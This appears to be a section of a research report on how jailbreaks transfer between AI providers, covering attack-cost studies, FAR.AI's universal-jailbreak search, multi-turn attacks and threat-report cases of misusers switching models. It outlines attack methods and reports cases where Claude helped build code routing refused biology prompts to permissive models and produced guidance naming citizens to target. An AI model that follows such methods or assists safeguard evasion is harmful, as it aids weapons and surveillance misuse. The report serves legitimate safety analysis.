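In the experiments described so far, the attacker mostly reused a text. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied attackers that write a new text for each target. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models and had them try to talk other models into answering harmful requests. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with four attack methods and up to 25 attempts at each request. Over 150 of the pairs had a commercial model as the target.

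The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both written as fractions, the capability gap between them is

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is positive if the attacker is more capable and negative if the target is. For each target, they fitted a line relating the gap to the attack success rate. With the median values across the targets, it is

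logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Take an attacker that scores 62%, roughly the level of the strongest one in the study. The formula gives the following success rates.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |

An attacker who has failed against the most capable model would thus do much better against a weaker one, even with no jailbreak to reuse. But the weaker model's help is less useful, so this matters mainly for tasks it can already do.

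A curve fitted to Qwen targets also predicted success against the commercial models well. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores implied. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made some of these models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Targets' capability correlates strongly with their vulnerability (R² = 0.83) only if the four are left out, so a company's own choices can outweigh the effect of capability. The price differences that Timm and colleagues found among leading models also seem to reflect safeguards more than general capability.

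The results imply that existing products become easier to attack whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model, because attackers can use it to write their jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest their deployed models after such a release. They also predict that human attackers whose ability stays the same will succeed less often as the targets improve. That prediction assumes that people attack in much the same way as the four automated methods, but a person can learn from one success and apply it to the next request. It also leaves out people who have an AI model write their attacks.

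### How useful a jailbroken model's answers are

Moving a jailbreak to another model is of little use if the answers are wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

A model that normally gets 90 questions out of 100 right, but only 45 when jailbroken, has a jailbreak tax of 50%. The calculation counts only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect it.

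It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, and then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, which set off the model's own safeguards. To check that odd wording wasn't causing the errors, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions.

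The tax ranged from almost zero for filling the prompt with many examples to 92% for some of the eight attacks that use a second model to rewrite the prompt. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest tax was 26%. Attacks that got past the safeguards equally often could have very different taxes, so a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee useful help if graders count any answer as a success. The tax was no lower for larger models when the researchers compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

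Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that jailbreaks reduced a stronger model's accuracy less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy under the jailbreaks, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

The two studies used different kinds of attack, which may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks were ciphers, and a better model makes fewer mistakes decoding them. The largest losses in the earlier study came from rewritten prompts. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

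Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact. In a preliminary test in which the model had to carry out a task by itself, they cut performance by 40% on average. A jailbreak may therefore degrade a model's performance more for someone who wants it to run a whole cyberattack than for someone looking up a fact.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their low tax is of limited use to an attacker. The exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text a classifier fails to flag. It got 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifier on three Claude models, and reduced the strongest model's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, so their results don't show whether text found this way would also get past another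 company's classifier.

Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who can jailbreak the strongest model may therefore get better help from it than from a weaker model that answers freely.

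## Tests of several providers' models under the same attacks

An attacker who switches providers faces a finished product with filters and monitors around it, whereas most laboratory experiments test the bare model. Several organisations have run the same attacks on competing products to see how much their defences differ. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the most detailed comparison, in June and July 2026. They tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, along with one earlier model from each of the Claude, GPT and Grok families.

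### How FAR.AI built its attacks

A jailbreak usually combines several techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 of them, mostly from public sources, and adapted each one to fit any harmful request. Twenty-three can carry the request by themselves, for example by placing it in a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 make an attack more persuasive, for instance by claiming authority or giving the model a persona. Seventeen change the form of the text by encoding it, translating it or turning it into an image. The other six are fixed follow-up messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

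These techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. Both sets covered the 23 main techniques about equally, so the red-teamer could not rely on a few favourites.

The researchers tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests in each field are for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and give no reason. The other half are less technical but state the harmful purpose openly. A universal jailbreak must succeed on at least 54 requests in a field, so it must work on at least 18 of the 36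 requests of each type.

Testing every combination on every request against all four models would have taken more than two million queries. The researchers avoided most of these queries by testing in three rounds of increasing size.

| Round | Requests per field | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 72 | 54 |

The filter applied separately to each model and field, so a combination could pass it for explosives on Grok and fail it everywhere else. It probably discarded few good jailbreaks, since one that scores 75% on average has only about a 3% chance of failing the first round through bad luck.

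### How FAR.AI calculated its prices

The researchers calculated the prices of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro by dividing what they spent on random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which implies that they spent about $3,700 on Grok and about $5,000 on Gemini.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations in random order, gives each a quick test on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on 103 requests to make sure that they are reliable:

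expected cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × d

Here c is the price of one query, s is the share of combinations that pass the quick test, and n is the average number of combinations the attacker tries before finding one that works. The last factor, d, corrects for near-duplicates. It is larger when the working jailbreaks resemble each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different jailbreaks.

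For example, if a query costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the quick test, n is 50 and d is 1.5, the attacker spends about $66. Giving every combination the full test would cost about $386. The saving was similar or larger in practice. A chemical weapons jailbreak for Gemini, for instance, cost an estimated $307 with the quick test and $3,300 without it.

The two methods can give very different prices for the same jailbreak. A universal jailbreak of Grok for cyberattacks costs $24 by simple averaging and $206 by the formula. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the lower figure. It also says the $58 attack worked in every field, but the researchers found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

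The $14,200 minimum for Claude and GPT comes from a statistical rule. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, which sets a minimum expected cost. The figure is the same for every model and field in which the researchers found no working combination, including biology on Grok. It therefore depends on how much they tested, and can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

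### Two weak models and two strong ones

The researchers counted the combinations that were universal in at least one field.

| Model | Out of 1,000 random combinations | Out of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Experience made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The published prices assume random search, so they are too high for an experienced attacker, who would hardly need to search at all.

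The red-teamer's attacks were also more likely to work in several fields. But they didn't reveal new kinds of weakness. Random attacks and expert attacks did best on nearly the same combinations of model and field, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

Timm and colleagues also asked each question ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the 360 questions at least once, Gemini and GPT answered one each, and Claude answered none. The jailbreaks were therefore responsible for nearly all of the successes.

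The same check shows where companies had placed their filters. Claude Fable 5's filters stopped every plain request before the model began to answer. In biology, all four companies blocked at least 80% of plain requests at this stage, and it was the only field where no model had a universal jailbreak. Outside biology, Google blocked almost nothing this early. These results fit the idea that early filtering works, but GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical and explosives jailbreak even though OpenAI blocked few of those plain requests in advance. SpaceXAI blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemical jailbreaks were the cheapest to find for Grok under the formula.

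The differences between companies also lasted from one model to the next. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Ten of the expert combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal combinations as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI's improvement would have sent an attacker who wanted help with biology elsewhere, but it wouldn't have hindered one who wanted help with explosives.

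### Techniques that work on more than one model

Many of the attacks worked on both of the weaker models, Grok and Gemini. Of the 500 expert combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same field. If Google had blocked all 231, at least half of them would still have been universal on Grok. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to either model.

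None of the attacks was universal on Claude or GPT. How often attacks transfer between two products therefore depends heavily on which products they are and which way the attacker moves. People who lose access to a well-defended product can find plenty of attacks that work on a poorly defended one, but people moving in the other direction can't.

Timm and colleagues also estimated how much each technique contributed by comparing the success rates of random combinations with and without it. They give examples of three techniques that raised the success rate on both weak models in every field, and three whose effect varied with the model and the field. The five techniques that the red-teamer favoured most all helped. Five that the red-teamer left out had almost no effect or made attacks worse, so combining as many techniques as possible isn't a good strategy. The researchers published this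 comparison between models only for Grok and Gemini, so it doesn't show whether the broadly useful techniques would at least weaken the defences of Claude or GPT.

New prompts built from well-known techniques worked hundreds of times. This fits the researchers' untested assumption that providers patch popular wordings but "what transfers is the underlying mechanism". If so, a company that patches a popular prompt would help its rivals more by telling them the technique behind it than by sharing its wording, especially if that technique works almost everywhere.

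### How reliable the comparison is

Among the responses that people also checked, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 71 of the 72 requests to score 54, the 75% threshold. The threshold would in effect be close to 100%, and many jailbreaks that work most of the time wouldn't count.

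In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 48 out of 72. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten biological jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3, and the estimate rests on only 60 real successes. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks on all four models is weaker evidence of good defences than it appears.

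The gap between the strong and weak models is better supported. People checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no attacks that had actually succeeded. The settings also favoured the weaker models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level of reasoning in the first round, while Gemini and Grok ran at a high level, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The security company F5 (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own security ranking in August 2026 and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

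FAR.AI didn't test whether the answers were correct or would help anyone. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters little because jailbreaks barely reduce the accuracy of the most capable models. Their evidence is the study by Zhu and colleagues, who tested only Claude models and mostly used ciphers. The accuracy of Grok's and Gemini's answers under these jailbreaks is unknown, so the count of universal jailbreaks doesn't measure danger.

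FAR.AI also does red-teaming work for AI developers. A company that has worked with FAR.AI may already have defences against the techniques it uses, and would then do better in this test than against other attackers. The test used mostly public techniques, which reduces this problem because any company could have prepared for them.

Another weakness is that the ranking ignores harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would come top. This is a concern with Claude Fable 5 because its biology filter was very strict at launch. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index of 56 models, avoids the problem by scoring both how often a model answers harmless requests and how often it refuses harmful ones. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because it covers only serious harms.

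### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI tested only attacks that were fixed in advance. It left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's answers, because these are expensive to run on hundreds of requests. Such methods can be especially effective against well-guarded models, so the lack of universal jailbreaks for Claude and GPT is only weak evidence that they would withstand a persistent attacker. A different kind of attack has reportedly broken GPT-5.6 Sol.

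The UK AI Security Institute lets its specialists adapt their attacks and measures how long they need to succeed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives rough times from the team's work with most of the leading developers.

| Comparison | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Latest models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
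| Other harmful requests and biological misuse on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute's team had found a universal jailbreak for every model it had tried. The difference between providers was about tenfold, much less than the difference in FAR.AI's prices. That may be because the specialists could work out a new approach when their first ideas failed, while FAR.AI's program moved on to the next combination. Five hours of a specialist's time would also normally cost far less than $14,200. The models in the talk date from 2025, and the best defences have improved since, but the comparison shows how much the price of a jailbreak depends on the attacker's method.

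The difference between the two models released six months apart was measured using attacks on biological safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the attack on the better-protected model took about 40 times as much effort to find but worked about as well as the easier one. Someone who received that attack from a specialist would not have to search for it.

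Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' spending on safeguards. In a contest the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link, but their attackers were AI models with a fixed set of methods, while the contest used human attackers.

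Attackers can also adapt during a conversation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Cisco researchers had compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages.

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |

The Claude models had the smallest increases. The models ranked differently under the two kinds of attack, so a provider that looks strong in a single-message test may not be the strongest against an attacker who continues the conversation. FAR.AI sent the same six follow-up messages whatever the model answered, which probably makes its results too favourable to models that weaken over a long conversation.

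Cisco's researchers also got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to The Next Web. FAR.AI's results for biology count only universal jailbreaks, so the two findings are compatible.

Tests on the ordinary products lead to a similar conclusion. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, covertly tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that each chatbot produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. The safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

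GAO's results can't be used to rank the platforms, because the plans differed between them (two were for bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid) and GAO doesn't say which platform produced which. The information in the plans wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it much faster than a person could. The tests do show that account suspension, one of the few safeguards FAR.AI's method leaves out, didn't stop a determined team.

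### Models released since July

Test results go out of date quickly. FAR.AI gave the companies its full findings before publication so they could fix the weaknesses, and a provider can adjust its filters without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers with the same biology prompts. Most of the models behaved much the same from early October to early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

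Gray Swan tests models as they come out, using attacks from its public contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. The results for three models from November 2026 are as follows.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

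OpenAI's models still did better than Google's. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a fairly small obstacle for someone who can automate the prompts, unless the provider notices the failures. But one success is far from a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't show whether FAR.AI's hundredfold difference in price has narrowed.

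In Gray Swan's contest later that month, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Models on the market thus still differ widely in how easily they can be broken, and the weakest may come from a company other than the four that FAR.AI tested.

SpaceXAI seems to have caught up on at least one measure. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank its newer Grok 4.7 High (93.3) third, behind Claude Sonnet 5 (98.0) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (94.6) but ahead of the more capable Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. If F5's tests are a good guide, a company can go from the bottom of a ranking to near the top within months, and an attacker who relied on its weak safeguards would have to find another provider.

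### How long patched attacks survive elsewhere

To measure how long an attack keeps working elsewhere after one provider patches it, researchers would have to confirm that the provider had blocked it and then keep trying it on other providers' models. The comparisons above mostly test every product at about the same time, so they show that one company resists an attack and another doesn't, but not whether the resistant company was ever vulnerable to it.

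In early 2025, the security firm KELA reported that an old persona jailbreak worked on R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released. The jailbreak dated from soon after the launch of ChatGPT, about two years earlier, and OpenAI had since patched it. An old technique can therefore become useful again when a new provider enters the market without the defences that established companies have built up.

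Even the exact wording of an attack can keep working for a long time. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. Another test that year covered 23 models from seven providers. A single jailbreak template succeeded on 84–100% of harmful requests to the nine most vulnerable models, although some companies had already fixed the flaw.

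FAR.AI's results suggest that whole classes of attack can keep working for more than a year. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness the researchers found belongs to a known class that other companies already defend against. Anthropic introduced its layered classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a similar system that July. Both companies have improved these defences since, so their rivals may be less than a year behind on some techniques. But in July 2026, attacks that failed on both companies' models still worked hundreds of times on Grok and Gemini.

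The delay comes partly from the money and staff needed to build and run defences. A company may know about a jailbreak for months before it decides that fixing it is worth the cost. Lack of information can't be the only cause, because both companies had publicly described the main parts of their defences, and many of the attacks came from public forums.

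## What misusers have been seen to do across providers

Attacks that fail on one company's model often work on another's, so a misuser whom one provider refuses or bans can usually switch to another. Most evidence on whether misusers do switch comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they found on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, contains the two clearest cases. In both, users turned to another company's model because Claude's safeguards hindered them.

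### Switching to weaker safeguards

Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, was covertly training its own models on Claude's answers. Before releasing GLM 5.3, it also tried to copy the hacking skills of the leading US models. It started with Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up on Fable because its safeguards against hacking spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. Anthropic says they did so "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

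This case is valuable because investigators rarely learn why an attacker moved, but it is a poor guide to ordinary criminals because Zhipu employs professional engineers and, in a related operation, rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Zhipu also moved part of the work to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, which mostly graded answers to hacking exercises that Zhipu had written. The other company's model solved the exercises. Anthropic doesn't quote the records behind its claim about Zhipu's motive, and it has a commercial interest in reporting that its newest safeguards drove an attacker to a competitor.

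The other case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to US models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers knew that blocked requests annoyed these customers, so they had the platform send a request to a competitor's model if Claude was going to refuse it.

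Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. They also wrote an automated test that ran prompts Claude normally refuses through the platform and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

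Software like this almost eliminates the effort of switching for the attacker. Once a developer has written the fallback, customers don't have to open a second account or even notice that a different model answered. The platform also kept using Claude for everything else, including editing papers from the same chikungunya research. A provider in this position loses only the dangerous requests, so its records may look as if the customer had dropped the subject.

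Anthropic doesn't say which model received the requests or how it responded, so we know the requests moved but not whether the scientists got the help they wanted. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. People who consider their work legitimate have a strong reason to look for a way around refusals, and they far outnumber terrorists. If providers block a lot of harmless biology, they may create a market for routing tools that misusers can also use.

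### An operation that went ahead without ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The user had already drafted a six-part plan that included spreading negative comments about her and sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

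The progress report covered five of the six parts and named a hashtag the campaign had launched. OpenAI's investigators found that hashtag on several websites from late October, attached to cartoons and videos that didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. The refusal therefore didn't stop the campaign, but it isn't clear that another model took ChatGPT's place. The user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, and 300 staff working on such operations in one province. With a detailed plan and that many people, the police may not have needed a model.

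The campaign achieved little. None of the videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and by the user's own count, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. An operation can thus continue after a refusal and still fail for other reasons.

OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back to have the report edited. If they had taken that job elsewhere too, OpenAI's records would have shown a refusal and nothing after it, just as they would for someone who had given up. Like the biology platform, this user kept using the provider that had refused, for work it was willing to do.

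### Staying and trying again

Many users whom Claude refused tried again on Claude. A company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia toned down its wording after refusals and carried on building its system. Claude refused to write a report for a user connected with Chinese domestic security, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who did better by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

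Rewording a request is quick and often works, so many misusers may never need to switch providers. In July 2026 the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 models with about 2,500 prompts based on real terrorism cases. Dexter Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, reports in *the handler was the app* that describing a request as research raised the share of prompts that models answered from 17% to 42%.

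Users also returned after bans, which do little to hinder people who have other accounts or stolen credentials. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Other attackers steal API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

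These users presumably thought Claude was worth the extra trouble, as the economic theory predicts for a model better than its rivals. But Anthropic sees only the people who come back to Claude, so these cases can't show that returning is more common than moving to another provider.

Safeguards can also push people towards weaker models from the same company. One researcher outside the US spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments that would adapt bird flu to mammals. All the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, and estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. If that estimate is right, the safeguards made the misuse less dangerous without stopping it.

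Apart from Zhipu's attempt, none of the cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Anthropic's more restricted Mythos models. That fits the idea that strong safeguards drive misusers elsewhere. However, Anthropic released Fable only in June 2026, near the end of the period the report covers, which left little time for misusers to try it or for investigators to catch them.

### Misusers seen at more than one provider

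In one case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its service, and Anthropic then found the same person using a Claude account to write political posts about Kenya in batches of 50. The user wanted the posts to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Some praised a government minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart.

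The person may have opened the Claude account after OpenAI took action, or may have used both services from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the dates, which would help settle this, or say whether the person asked Claude for anything that ChatGPT had refused. Most models can easily write short political posts, so the person could have used many other services.

Misusers often use several models simply to divide up the work. A Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps in which customers unknowingly chatted with AI characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 of the characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the characters' messages, a small model from another developer suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model edited profile pictures. Nothing in the case suggests that a refusal led the studio to add the other models. The Bangladeshi news operation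 probably also used another company's model for its pictures, because Claude couldn't generate images.

Some misusers combine a commercial model with one they run themselves. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected it to a model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but couldn't affect the system already in use.

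Both of these users may have chosen local models for reasons other than avoiding refusals. An intelligence service has good reasons to keep secret data on its own computers, even if a commercial model would do what it asked. Still, a misuser who has set up a local model can keep using it after a provider bans them.

### Boko Haram's use of six model families

The most detailed account from misusers themselves is a July 2026 study of AI use by Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, based it on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They named six families of models: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both of the movement's main factions had set up special units to consult these models about weapons, tactics and planning, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools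 to Plan Attacks*.

The units had five to 20 people and took questions from commanders, while ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms with help from contacts in Islamic State. Foreign instructors taught selected members how to write prompts and get past safeguards. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

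Interviewees said that the models sometimes refused questions about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but they considered the refusals manageable. Trained members reworded the request or asked their instructors for help. If a provider blocked an account or it became risky to use, they moved to another one. One former commander told Juelich that "boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions". Another described presenting a request as research for a film, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

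It is less clear whether members switched models after a refusal. HSToday describes them moving between accounts, but those could all have been with the same company. ASIS International reports that they mixed tools to get the answers they wanted, so that if one model refused, another could "likely" provide the information. In The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, the terrorism expert Daniel Byman likewise describes terrorist groups as "mixing and matching" systems to avoid safeguards.

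None of these articles describes a case in which one named model refused a question and another then answered it. The study is therefore good evidence that a terrorist group had access to several providers at once and worked hard to get around refusals, but weaker evidence that it used one company's model to replace another's. Still, a unit with trained staff and existing subscriptions could switch in seconds, so it would be surprising if its members had never tried a refused question on another company's model.

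Accounts of the study disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The accounts agree more closely about the period the interviewees described. The New York Times reports that the methods generally date from no later than the end of 2024, and ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024.

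Those methods predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's layered classifiers, so the former members were mostly describing older, weaker safeguards. Their tricks might not work on the best-guarded models today. But stronger safeguards also give such a group more reason to switch models. In 2024 a trained member could apparently get past most refusals by rewording the request, but might now find it much easier to try a model with weaker defences.

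Ingram points out that the interviews are not server logs and don't prove that AI made the fighters more lethal. Because the factions restricted access, some interviewees may have been repeating what they had heard from the specialists. Google told The New York Times that its experts had reviewed the work and found the answers too vague to result in misuse. Juelich doesn't claim to have measured how much the models helped.

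Juelich draws the weakest-link conclusion herself, telling the Washington Examiner, "We are only as strong as the weakest one." Her interviews support one assumption behind it, that a dangerous group can access many providers, but they don't show how often the group used that access.

### Why providers see so little of it

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is much larger than any set of case studies, but it has no information about which providers the account holders had used before or moved to afterwards. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify the hacking techniques involved, so the sample may leave out people who made one request, were refused and left.

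The study also counts each account as one attacker, so a person who came back after a ban could appear in the sample as two attackers, and someone like the Bangladeshi news producer as 29. To measure how often banned people return, the researchers would first have to group the accounts by owner.

Movement between providers is hard to detect from a single company's data. One of the study's main findings is that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. But the share would also rise if less serious attackers moved to other companies. Suppose Anthropic banned 100 accounts in the first half, 33 of them at least medium-risk. If 41 of the 67 low-risk users had gone elsewhere and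 nothing else had changed, the share would have risen to 33 out of 59, or 56%. There is no evidence that this happened, but data from one provider can't rule it out.

Comparing two companies' records helps, but it can overstate or understate how many misusers move between them. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people. 300 of them then move to a rival, and another 400 were already using it. The rival catches 10% of the misusers on its service, and the companies link one in five of those caught to the earlier ban.

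| | People | Caught by the rival | Linked to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved after the ban | 300 | 30 | 6 |
| Already used both | 400 | 40 | 8 |

The companies would find only 14 people in common, so migration would look rare even though 300 people moved. More than half of those 14 didn't move. Both problems make cases like the Kenyan one hard to interpret.

Resellers add to the problem because users may not know which model they are using. One group of criminals sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek did the reverse, secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 from Moonshot in ten days. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of an individual to what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi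 model. In Anthropic's logs, such a user would look like a misuser who had switched to Claude, even though they never chose to.

The published cases aren't a random sample. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. These cases can show that some blocked users move to other providers and how they do it, but not what share of them move. Dividing the number of known movers by the number of bans would therefore give a meaningless rate.

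### What a before-and-after study would need

None of these reports tracks the same misusers before and after a ban or safeguard change. A study that did would need records that follow people between providers. It would also need a comparison group, because misusers may try new models for reasons unrelated to being blocked, such as a price cut or a better release.

Suppose a provider has identified two similar groups of 500 misusers, and bans one group in March and the other in May. Researchers check how many people in each group use a rival's model in February and in April.

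| | Used the rival in February | Used the rival in April |
|---|---|---|
| Banned in March | 40% | 60% |
| Not banned until May | 40% | 45% |

Use of the rival rises by 20 percentage points in the first group and by 5 in the second. The 15-point difference is an estimate of how much movement the ban caused. If the researchers had instead counted everyone who used the rival in April, they would have overestimated the movement fourfold, at 60%.

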